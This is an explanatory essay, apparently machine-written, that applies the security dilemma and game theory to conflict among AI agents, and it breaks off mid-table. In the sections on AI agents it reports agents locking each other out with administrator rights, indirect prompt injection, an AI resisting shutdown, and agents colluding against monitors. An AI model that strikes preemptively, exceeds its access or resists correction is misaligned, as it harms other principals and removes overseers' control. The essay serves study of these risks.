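# The Security Dilemma Among AI Agents: How Fear of Stealth and Deception Can Turn Cooperation into Conflict

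## What a security dilemma is

A security dilemma is a situation in which what one party does to be safe makes others less safe, so parties that all want peace may end up in conflict. The idea comes from the study of relations between states, where scholars have used it since 1950 to explain arms races and some wars. The same logic can apply to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing their own actions. Suppose two agents work for different owners on a shared computer system. Each has enough access to lock the other out, and an agent that loses its access fails at its task. The two might fight even though each relies on data that the other maintains and neither would gain from the other's absence.

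Neither agent can check what the other is about to do. Suppose the first agent thinks the second might lock it out, and the only sure way to prevent this is to lock out the second agent first. If the first agent considers a lockout likely enough, it should strike. The second agent can follow the same reasoning, so it has grounds to expect an attack and therefore to make one itself. This requires neither malice nor emotion, since "fear" in an AI agent means only that it expects an attack. In what follows, "attack" means to strike, lock out or disable the other party, and "restraint" means leaving it alone.

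### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it. Each gathers power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Because no group is ever completely secure, the competition has no natural stopping point.

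The historian Herbert Butterfield (1950) came to a similar view by studying past wars in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*. He argued that people in the middle of a conflict see only the enemy's sins, but historians writing long afterwards often find that each side was half right and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes.

Booth and Wheeler (2008) point out in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that Herz and Butterfield traced the fear to different sources. Herz traced it to the structure of a world without a common authority, where groups must "kill or perish". Butterfield thought it arose because leaders cannot enter into the fears of those on the other side. They know that they mean no harm, so they cannot see how their own precautions look to others. An authority able to enforce agreements would do much to solve Herz's problem, but solving Butterfield's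 would require some way of seeing into the other side's intentions.

### When the dilemma is severe

States with no authority above them all face this predicament, but they are not always at war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) set out to explain why the danger varies so much. He observed that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe, and contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain between the world wars needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid the coasts and cut off the trade of any other seafaring state, whatever the British intended.

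Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence, which he divides into cost and timing. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, a state can answer its neighbour's build-up with a smaller one, the neighbour's reply will be smaller again, and the arms race dies out. Timing concerns whether, in a crisis, a state does better to strike first with the forces it already has or to absorb the blow. If striking first is better, tension alone can be a reason to go to war, because each side has grounds for preemption, which means attacking first because it expects to be attacked.

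The other variable is whether defensive measures can be told from offensive ones. Fixed fortifications can keep an invader out but cannot invade anyone. Missiles on submarines, with the technology of the 1970s, were poor weapons against other submarines, so each superpower could build more of them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Most cases are murkier. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the wars, remarked that the answer depends on which end of the weapon one is looking at, and even forts can serve an aggressor by covering one frontier while its army crosses another. Jervis nonetheless thought that a rough sorting was often possible. He counted weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive, which he saw as the principle behind laws against carrying concealed weapons. (Whether stealth makes cooperation unravel altogether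 is a claim that needs a formal argument of its own.)

The ability to tell defence from offence matters more than whether defence has the advantage, because a defensive advantage only softens the dilemma. When protection looks different from preparation for attack, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they build, and they get some warning if one of them becomes aggressive. Jervis combines the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

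| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive measures look like offensive ones** | World 1: doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. | World 2: the dilemma exists, but states may be able to be secure at the same time. |
| **Defensive measures look different** | World 3: no dilemma as such, but aggression can pay. Peaceful states can behave differently from aggressors, and there is warning. | World 4: doubly stable. |

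Jervis thought most of history comes closest to world 2. His main example of world 1 is Europe before 1914, though its leaders were mistaken in believing they were in that world. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, with relatively few losses, and statesmen expected future wars to be the same. They tied themselves to allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets, and believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. In fact, trenches and machine guns had given the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the powers had understood the technology they already had, they would have been in world 4, and in the summer of 1914 they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

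The navies' behaviour is evidence for this. Everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it hopeless to attack a fleet in port, so at the start of the war each navy prepared to defend itself. In the same war, the same governments sent their armies to attack. Still, ten years later Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, was more cautious about how much the mistaken faith in attack explains. German leaders also believed that time was against them, and they might have chosen a preventive war even if they had correctly judged the strength of the defence. Knowing that the fighting would last four years would probably have held them back.

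### Fear and temptation as games

Game theory separates two situations that look alike from outside. Each of two agents chooses to restrain itself or to attack, and each can end up with one of four payoffs:

- **R**, when both restrain themselves
- **T**, for attacking a party that restrains itself
- **P**, when both attack
- **S**, for being attacked while restrained

In the tables below 4 is an agent's best outcome and 1 its worst, with the first agent's payoff written first.

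**Assurance game, or stag hunt (R > T > P > S)**

| | Second agent restrains | Second agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent restrains** | R, R (4, 4) | S, T (1, 3) |
| **First agent attacks** | T, S (3, 1) | P, P (2, 2) |

**Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S)**

| | Second agent restrains | Second agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent restrains** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (1, 4) |
| **First agent attacks** | T, S (4, 1) | P, P (2, 2) |

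The only difference is that R and T have changed places. It changes everything about why the agents fight.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. In the assurance game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium because an agent that switched to attack would see its payoff drop from 4 to 3. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, since an agent that stopped attacking while the other continued would drop from 2 to 1. Which one the agents reach depends on what each expects of the other. The game's second name comes from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can trap a stag if they all keep their posts, but any one of them may run off after a rabbit. All of them prefer the stag, but a hunter may still leave because he suspects that another hunter has not understood the plan, cannot control himself, or doubts a third. Jervis adds that voicing such suspicions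 makes matters worse, because it gives the others reason to doubt the one who spoke.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's best move does not depend on what it expects the other agent to do. If the other restrains itself, attacking yields 4 instead of 3; if the other attacks, attacking yields 2 instead of 1. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium in a single round, although both agents would prefer mutual restraint. The agents attack out of temptation, and would do so even if each were certain of the other's restraint.

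A party with the first ranking is a security seeker, which attacks only out of fear. A party with the second is an exploiter, which attacks whenever it would gain from it. The two agents on the shared system are both security seekers, but neither can be sure that the other is one, or that the other is sure about it.

How much doubt it takes to start a fight depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their order. The tolerance threshold is the highest probability of attack at which restraint is still the better choice. Jervis thought that S, the loss from being caught defenceless, drives the dilemma most strongly. A hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to go after the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could wait for an aggressor to show itself. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not safely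 wait, and its chancellor Metternich claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller neighbours. A party that can survive the first blow can let the other move first and then respond, so it has much less reason to attack first.

Cooperation becomes more likely as R or S rises, as T or P falls, and as each side grows more confident of the other's restraint. But lowering P helps only up to a point. If mutual attack becomes worse for each side than being attacked without attacking back, and each would still like to exploit the other, the game becomes chicken. In chicken, expecting an attack is a reason to give way, and a reckless party can use that to extort concessions.

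General accounts often describe the security dilemma as a prisoner's dilemma. The confusion is partly understandable, because Jervis analysed the prisoner's dilemma together with the stag hunt, reasoning that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely comes to resemble a stag hunt, and he sometimes blurred the two himself. His example of a many-sided prisoner's dilemma is the white population of Rhodesia in the 1970s. He assumed they were willing to stay if most of the others stayed, but anxious to leave early if there was going to be an exodus, which makes this an assurance game. The remedy also fits an assurance game, since guaranteed compensation for those who left late would have raised S and so made people readier to stay.

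Calling the security dilemma a single-round prisoner's dilemma leaves out what makes it a dilemma. In that game, no player wants only security, because each does best by defecting whatever the other intends. Finding out the other side's intentions would therefore be pointless, and inspections and reassurance would help only if they also changed the payoffs. In an assurance game, they can be enough to secure cooperation by themselves. But an assurance game has only two moves, while real parties can choose from a range of precautions. The dilemma in Jervis's strict sense is that those precautions can look like, or be, preparations for attack.

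### Spirals and deterrence

When one party does something worrying, the other faces what Booth and Wheeler call a dilemma of interpretation (is this defence or preparation for attack?) and a dilemma of response (should one reassure or threaten?). MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) compares two models of how wars begin, which give opposite advice on the response.

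In the spiral model, conflict grows from misread motives. One side threatens or punishes the other, expecting better behaviour. The other, frightened or angry, becomes more hostile. The first side concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, so two parties with only minor differences can end up at war. Jervis describes such a misreading in the Korean War. As American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders were still sure that it had had nothing to fear, so they took the intervention as proof of unremitting hostility.

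*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, because states that want only security can drive each other into competition without misreading each other or making an error of reasoning. A 2018 set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes instead uses "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception feeds, and calls the rest "tragic spirals."

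The deterrence model assumes an adversary that really is aggressive and meets too little opposition. Concessions meant to satisfy the adversary convince it that threats work, so it demands more. When the conceding side finally decides to stand firm, the adversary does not believe the warning and goes too far.

The remedies are opposite because a security seeker and an exploiter react differently to the same act. A show of strength makes a security seeker more afraid of being attacked, which is the only thing that could make it strike, but it deters an exploiter by reducing what it can hope to gain. Conciliation reassures a security seeker but encourages an exploiter to demand more. Jervis therefore thinks that supporters of the two models really disagree about what a particular adversary wants. The British governments of the 1930s had concluded from the First World War that needless hostility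 causes wars, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited and partly legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but Hitler was an exploiter.

According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is probing to see whether others have discovered its aims. An aggressor that sincerely believes it is innocent will see a threat as unprovoked, so concessions may be safer. Concessions are riskier if the other side is strong, or if what it demands would increase its power to take more. When a party cannot tell which kind of adversary it faces, Jervis recommends combining firmness with credible reassurance, so that a wrong assumption does not lead to disaster. He admits that neither statesmen nor scholars have worked out how to do this.

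### The case for greed

Sceptics in international relations doubt that fear causes war as often as this account suggests. They argue that most wars happen because someone wants something and is prepared to fight for it, and that the spiral of suspicion beforehand is a symptom. Japan and the United States exchanged increasingly hostile moves through the 1930s, ending with the oil embargo and Pearl Harbor. Each misread the other at times, but Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept it. Better information would have shown both sides that their conflict was real. The historian Patrice Higonnet described the Seven Years' War as a war that no one wanted, and Geoffrey Blainey replied that the stake from the start was mastery of North America. Jervis, who reports both disputes, accepts the sceptics' general warning that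 rising hostility on both sides does not show that either has overestimated the threat.

Nazi Germany is the hardest case for the view that fear causes every war, because it risked its own survival for the chance to remake the world. Historians also disagree about 1914, the standard example of a war caused by fear. Fritz Fischer blamed Germany's bid for world power. According to an essay in Mises Daily, Butterfield rejected this and stressed Germany's justified fear of a growing Russia.

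These cases show that fear does not explain all wars, but they do not show that greed explains most of them. One reason for doubt is Jervis's judgement in 1988 that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. A count of wars by motive would settle the matter, but motives are the hardest thing to establish from the historical record. Jervis (2001) observes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If states could identify the motive from conduct alone, they would recognise a security dilemma when they were in one and try to deal with it.

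Archives don't always settle whether a state acted out of fear or aggression. Recent scholarship suggested to Jervis that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to gain leverage over West Berlin, which makes the move look offensive. But he wanted that leverage largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to shore up East Germany, which suggests fear. In a "deep" security dilemma, both sides would settle for safety, but no available arrangement would make them both safe. Jervis warns that trying to conciliate a state whose insecurity nothing can relieve is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor, even though the state's motives are defensive.

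## Where AI agents resemble states and where they differ

Four conditions make the security dilemma severe between states. No authority stands above them, none can be sure what the others want, striking first brings an advantage, and defensive measures look like preparations for attack. The last two are Jervis's variables. AI agents meet these conditions only in some settings, depending largely on who owns the agents, what access they have, and whether someone can undo the damage.

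Researchers who study groups of AI agents treat the security dilemma as part of a broader problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. The paper defines conflict as any outcome for which some alternative would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. This definition covers overfishing a shared lake as well as war.

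This definition covers wasteful outcomes but not all aggression, so it suits agents that attack out of fear better than agents that attack for gain. In the assurance game, every outcome except mutual restraint counts as conflict, because both agents like mutual restraint best. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that attacks a restrained one gets its highest payoff, and any change that helped the victim would hurt the attacker. That outcome is not conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, though the victim's owner would probably consider it conflict.

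### Who could stop a fight

Unlike states, agents with a single owner have a superior who can give them all orders, take away their permissions or shut them down, but an owner who isn't watching can't enforce anything. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and in many of the four-hour runs one agent used its administrator rights to lock the rest out. Having a common superior throughout was not enough to prevent this. Fear was only part of the cause, because the program could end up in only one language and so the agents' tasks did conflict.

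On a platform that several owners share, the operator can suspend an account or cut one agent off from the others. But it usually doesn't know what each owner told its agent to do. If two accounts revoke each other's access within the same minute, the operator may not be able to tell which one was defending itself.

Some evidence shows how much an enforcer can help agents cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by leaving cooperation to the others. In single rounds, the modern models never cooperated. The researchers then tested several ways to make cooperation more rewarding, and contracts and mediators worked best. Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. A mediator is a third party that chooses a move for every player that delegates to it. Both need someone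 to carry out the agreement faithfully.

Nobody holds that position by default on the open internet. Two agents may run in different countries, on machines that belong to different companies. Their owners can go to court, but a lawsuit takes months, and one agent can lock the other out in seconds. Hammond and colleagues add that in a large and varied network, it is hard even to establish who was responsible for a breach. Of the three settings, this one is closest to the world Herz described.

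### Motives that others cannot see

Normally, only an agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, knows its instructions, and the principal can lie about what kind of agent it is running. Other agents have to judge the agent by its behaviour, much as a foreign ministry judges other states.

In one respect agents are harder to read than states, because an outsider can change an agent's goal in the middle of an interaction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that the developer's instructions should take precedence, then the operator's, then the user's, and last anything from the environment, such as a web page or a file. In practice, most agents place a high level of trust in that last source. Someone who plants instructions in a web page can therefore redirect an agent that reads it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.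 Even proof that a principal gave peaceful instructions would therefore not establish what its agent will do next.

Agents are also poorly prepared to judge one another. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers do not currently train agents based on language models to deal with competing or adversarial agents, although agents that serve different users increasingly meet. The agents in Anthropic's experiment mistook another worker's incompatible orders for sabotage, an error close to the one Butterfield used to explain war.

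### The advantage of striking first

An agent can revoke another's access before any human notices, which gives an advantage to whichever agent moves first. Shared permissions increase this advantage. If two agents both have administrator rights on a server, either can remove the other's rights, and the one that acts first keeps control.

Easy copying also helps attackers, because many copies of an agent can look for a weakness at once. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) concludes that offence has a persistent advantage. Attacking agents can probe a huge number of openings and change tactics at machine speed, while defenders have to avoid false alarms, ration their resources and keep services running.

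*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a test in which AI agents competed to break into each other's machines while protecting their own. When a successful defence also had to keep the service available, there was no statistically significant difference between how often defenders succeeded and how often attackers got in. Attacks that needed several steps often failed to finish within the 15-minute limit. This does not prove that the two sides are equal, and the result could change with faster models or a longer contest, but it is evidence against the idea that attackers must always have the advantage.

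An agent has little reason to strike first, even with a 90% chance of success, if the victim can restore everything in five minutes and then respond. Software is easier to protect and restore than territory. Backups preserve data, isolation keeps one agent away from another's machines, and rollback returns a system to its condition before the attack. All of these raise S, the payoff for being attacked while restrained, which raises the tolerance threshold. Copying an agent to a separate machine can help in the same way because the copy survives the first attack, a little like a missile on a submarine.

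These protections fail if the attacker can reach them. An agent with administrator rights over the backups can delete them along with everything else, and rollback cannot undo a leak or a missed deadline. So when people set up a system and assign permissions, they largely determine how much an agent gains by striking first, often without realising it.

It is less clear what happens with more than two agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that most analysis of offence and defence compares one attacker with one defender, while open networks contain many agents with different skills and incentives. In such a network, an agent has a reason to hold back, because winning one fight may alarm all the other agents, but it also has more agents to fear.

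### Defence that looks like attack

An agent that scans a shared server for security holes to fix does much the same thing as one looking for a way in. Deleting unused accounts is routine maintenance, but an agent whose account is deleted may see it as hostile. Monitoring another agent's activity can give warning of an attack and also reveal the best time to launch one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding software vulnerabilities can be used for both attack and defence, and that work on defensive AI can unpredictably shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

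States already have this problem with their human hackers. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) argues that two nations that mean each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. His example comes from leaked documents of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. To protect American networks from a group of Chinese hackers, the NSA broke into five of the computers the group used. It obtained information useful to its defenders, including the hackers' next targets and the source code of their tools. If China had discovered the intrusion, it would have had little reason to think it defensive.

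Buchanan compares a defensive intrusion with stationing troops in a rival's territory. The troops might give early warning of an invasion, but their presence would itself be an invasion. States tolerate spying more than they would ever tolerate foreign soldiers, so a defensive intrusion is less provocative. But the intruder can quickly use the same access for sabotage.

Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva raise a similar worry about AI in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They imagine two states that use AI agents for offensive and defensive cyber operations. The offensive agents learn that more complex and aggressive attacks get them further into the target's network, while the defensive agents learn that active defence works better than passive defence. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, both sides could end up launching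 attacks with consequences outside the computer networks.

Only half of this hypothetical scenario is a security dilemma. The offensive agents behave as exploiters whatever the other side does, because their job is to attack. The defensive agents fit the pattern if active defence includes acting inside the opponent's systems, because in seeking safety they then do what the other state fears.

Some precautions, such as backing up one's own files or limiting who can read them, threaten nobody, much like the fortifications Jervis describes. An agent with such options can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, but it will alarm them if its only available protection is to remove their access.

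### What changes when the parties are not states

A principal or platform operator can switch off an AI agent, whereas nobody can switch off a state. This favours peace between agents because someone can stop a fight early, but it can also create a new dilemma between an agent and the people able to switch it off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which a human authority can trust a very capable AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. When the AI has no incentive of its own to seize control, the game can have both a peaceful equilibrium and one in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. When the AI does have that incentive, it is an exploiter, so reassurance is useless and conflict is the only equilibrium.

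States nearly always want to survive, whereas an AI agent need not care about its own survival. This indifference weakens the motive for preemption but does not remove it, because an agent that wants only to finish its task still loses if a rival locks it out, unless another agent can finish the task in its place. It can also make an agent harder to deter, because the threat of deletion won't work on an agent that has nothing to lose by being deleted.

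An agent can also ask its principal what to do. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) analyses an agent that faces an adversary, is unsure exactly which game it is playing, and can refer the decision to a human. Typically, the more uncertain the agent is, the more it gains by asking, unless it expects the human to give harmful instructions. This is encouraging, because the uncertainty that might lead an agent to strike first also gives it a reason to consult its principal.

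But asking takes time, and the agent is exposed while it waits. Human supervision can also fail even when the human has a chance to intervene. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it but chose to trust it.

Promises are a further difficulty. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment is credible if others believe it will be kept. States can go to war because they cannot make credible commitments. One explanation of the war in 1914 is that Russia could not assure Germany that it would not use its growing power to expand. Software might make commitments more credible, because a program can carry out a promise automatically, but it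 can carry out a threat just as reliably, which makes extortion easier. Some commitments are also credible only if no human can intervene, so an agent's ability to consult its principal, which helps to prevent rash attacks, can make its promises less believable.

#### Copies of the same model

Thousands of AI agents may run on the same model, whereas no two states share a decision-maker. An agent that believes its counterpart reasons exactly as it does has grounds to expect that if it shows restraint, the other will too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by assuming that an agent considering a change of strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability *b*, and otherwise to carry on as before.

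The effect appears in the games from the previous section if the rankings from 1 to 4 are treated as amounts. Suppose two agents in the assurance game are attacking each other, so each receives 2. An agent that switches to restraint expects 4*b* + 1(1 − *b*), or 1 + 3*b*. This is more than 2 once *b* exceeds one third, so mutual attack stops being stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that abandons mutual restraint expects 2*b* + 4(1 − *b*), or 4 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches one half, this is no better than the 3 it already receives, so even exploiters would restrain themselves.

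Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to reason this way, since one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Language models also differ in how they respond to similarity. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar their opponent was in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, with ten trials at each similarity level. Six always attacked at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini attacked at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity but in none at 100%. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, which suggests that an exploiter could gain by falsely claiming to be similar.

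Sharing a model does not guarantee a high *b* either. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would also need the same instructions, which agents with different principals do not have. The three agents that fought over the programming language all ran on the same model. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves significantly changed how much they cooperated in a repeated game in which players contribute to a common pool.

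Similarity between agents can also make conflict worse. When Anthropic had copies of a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, the copies settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. If an ambiguous event leads one copy to expect an attack, it will probably lead the others to expect one too. A population of copies may contain no cautious member, whereas among states a cautious government may hold back while a nervous one panics.

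#### Open code and short reputations

An AI agent could in principle read another agent's code and work out what it will do, which gives agents a possible route to trust that no government has. This favours peace, but Hammond and colleagues observe that it has not yet been used in practice.

Agents' short lives can make trust and cooperation harder to sustain. A state that breaks a treaty will still exist next year and its neighbours will remember what it did, whereas an agent may exist for only an hour. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to earn little trust by default, because they can persuade, deceive and hide what they do, and because their deployers can easily create or destroy them from a distance. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, repeated play supported cooperation when the same players kept meeting, but cooperation fell drastically when partners changed. Permanent identifiers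 could help by linking each agent to a record of its past behaviour. Owners and developers last longer than their agents and have reputations to protect, but this restrains an agent only if others can find out whose it is.

### Would alignment or central control remove the dilemma?

One might object that the security dilemma among AI agents is a symptom of faulty AI. Hammond and colleagues call a system aligned if it acts according to its principal's values and preferences. If every agent were aligned and no principal wanted conflict, it seems that none should occur.

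Two AI agents can end up in conflict even if both are perfectly faithful to their principals. In an assurance game whose payoffs are exactly what the principals want, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, and an agent that thinks an attack is likely enough serves its principal best by striking first. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, warned that systems can fail through their interactions even when no designer intends them to conflict. Hammond and colleagues go further and say that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous outcomes.

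Alignment helps because it removes agents that attack for aims their principals never had, and because an aligned agent should want to check with its principal before it does anything irreversible. Two aligned agents would start a fight that neither principal wants only if they failed to find a peaceful solution and consulting their principals failed to stop them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* describes how this might happen with AI far more powerful than today's. Developers might lock in designs that cannot solve problems of information and commitment, the systems might unintentionally corrupt what their overseers want, or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct a misunderstanding. These are only possibilities, but they show that alignment does not rule out such conflict by definition.

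When principals have opposed aims, their agents may fight because they serve those aims faithfully. Better agents can do less to prevent this kind of conflict. Hammond and colleagues think that completely opposed aims are fairly rare, but that well-meaning people are often drawn into conflict anyway.

Central control is a better answer to the dilemma itself because it supplies the missing authority. It can work for one owner's agents if a person or automatic system monitors them and can act quickly enough. When agents have different owners, rival companies or states must accept a common controller. Hammond and colleagues doubt that a remedy will work if it depends on changing the objectives of agents developed by independent, self-interested parties.

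Controlling each agent also does not guarantee control of the group. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites a result that agents can each be corrigible (willing to accept human correction) and yet be incorrigible together. He also warns that preventing conflict and preventing collusion are competing aims. Many AI safety plans use one system to check another, and they fail if the two cooperate too well. A controller that taught all its agents to trust each other would have fewer conflicts to stop, but it could no longer rely on one agent to report another.

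## How much mistrust it takes to start a conflict

When no controller can step in, each agent has to judge for itself whether restraint is worth the risk. In the assurance game, that depends on the four payoffs and on how likely the agent thinks an attack is.

### The tolerance threshold

Suppose an agent believes that the other will attack with probability *q*. If it restrains itself, it receives R when the other does the same and S when the other attacks, so it can expect (1 − *q*)R + *q*S. If it attacks, it can expect (1 − *q*)T + *q*P. Restraint is the better choice as long as

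*q* < (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The right-hand side is the tolerance threshold. R − T is what the agent loses by attacking a party that would have left it alone, and P − S is what it loses by holding back against a party that attacks. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) wrote the same condition as odds. A player compares the odds of being attacked with the loss from attacking wrongly divided by the loss from wrongly holding back.

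Let R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1. If S = 0, each mistake lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. Now suppose a lockout would also destroy work the agent can't recover, so that S = −6. Holding back wrongly now lowers its payoff by 7, and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 7), or 1/8. Before, the agent would have tolerated a 49% chance of attack, but now it should strike at 13%. The threshold fell only because being surprised became more harmful. The agent is no greedier, since it still likes mutual restraint best and would gain no more than before from attacking.

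Greater temptation can also lower the threshold. With S = 0, raising T from 3 to 3.8 lowers the threshold to 1/6, although the agent still prefers peace.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) point out in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that peace requires trust in both directions. Suppose everyone knows that the first agent is a security seeker, but the first agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the second is an exploiter. If the threshold for attacking is 1/8, the first agent attacks. If the second agent knows about this suspicion, it expects the attack and strikes as well, even though it is a security seeker and doesn't doubt the first agent's motives.

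Low mistrust makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Game theorists compare the two equilibria using risk dominance. MIT OpenCourseWare slides describe the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly, as the one a player should choose if it has no idea what the other will do and treats both moves as equally likely. In these games, mutual restraint is risk-dominant if the threshold is above 1/2, and mutual attack is risk-dominant if it is below. With S = 0, the threshold is exactly 1/2. With S = −6, mutual attack is risk-dominant, even though it gives each agent 1 and peace would give each 4.

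### One attacker among many

On a server that many agents share, a single attacker may be able to cause the full damage, so an agent has to estimate the chance that at least one of the others will attack. If there are *n* others and each attacks independently with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 2%, the risk is 11.4% among six others and 13.2% among seven. An agent with a threshold of 1/8 should therefore restrain itself in the smaller group and attack in the larger one, although no individual has become more dangerous. An agent with a threshold of 1/2 should restrain itself among 34 others but attack among 35. For the first agent to remain peaceful among a hundred others, each of them would have to attack less than about once in 750 occasions.

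Risk builds up over time just as it does with more agents. Schelling analysed a game in which two players take turns and either can attack at any turn. If one of them has a 2% chance of attacking at each of seven turns, the risk of an attack by that player over the whole game is again 13.2%. If the other player finds this risk too high, their best option is to attack at the first opportunity.

The calculation for groups makes two assumptions that may not hold. It treats the agents as independent, but if the seven others are copies that always act alike, the chance that at least one attacks stays at 2%. It also assumes that striking first protects an agent from seven others as well as from one. An agent that can disable only two of them is still exposed to the other five, so striking first is often less useful in a large group.

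### Fear of the other's fear

So far *q* has been a given number. But an agent may also fear that the other will attack out of fear, and the other may fear the same. In Schelling's example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, perhaps for the same reason. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could multiply a small initial danger between two rational players into a large one.

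His answer was mostly no. In his main example, each player gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for being caught off guard, which makes the threshold 1/2. He then gave each player a fixed probability of attacking by accident or irrationally, and let both players know these probabilities. At 20% each, restraint is worth 0.64 to a player and attack 0.4, so both choose restraint. If one player's probability rises to 80%, the other has to attack in self-defence, and the unreliable player foresees this and attacks on purpose.

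There is no gradual build-up between these cases. If the basic danger is above the threshold for either player, both attack. If it is below the threshold for both, each can see that the other has no reason to strike first, so neither has anything to fear beyond the original accidents.

One of Schelling's variations shows that a player can be better off without the ability to surprise. Suppose the first player has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally and the second has a 20% chance. The second player, though more reliable, attacks, partly because it might catch the first off guard, and both get 0. If the second player gained nothing from a surprise attack, it would prefer restraint, which is worth 0.08. Schelling compares the players to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they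 can't do business.

The multiplier does appear if fear changes the probability of an attack instead of settling a decision. A nervous householder becomes more likely to shoot, the burglar sees this and becomes more nervous, and this in turn makes the householder more nervous. Schelling found the same pattern in groups that decide by vote and in players that rely on an imperfect warning system. A player that fears attack may set its alarm to go off more easily, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives the other player a reason to do the same. An agent built on a language model may resemble the nervous householder, because such models usually choose their words partly at random, so alarming information could make an attack more likely without making it certain.

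#### How fear spreads through a population

Schelling's rational players know each other's payoffs. If agents have different thresholds and can't see one another's, fear can spread even when every agent calculates perfectly.

Imagine a large population in which each agent will meet one other at random. The agents know how thresholds are distributed but not whom they will meet. Five per cent are exploiters, which attack regardless. Another 10% can't tolerate a 5% chance of attack, so they attack too, which brings the total to 15%. That is too much for a further 15% of agents, and the process continues:

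| If agents expect this share to attack | this share attacks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 15% | 30% |
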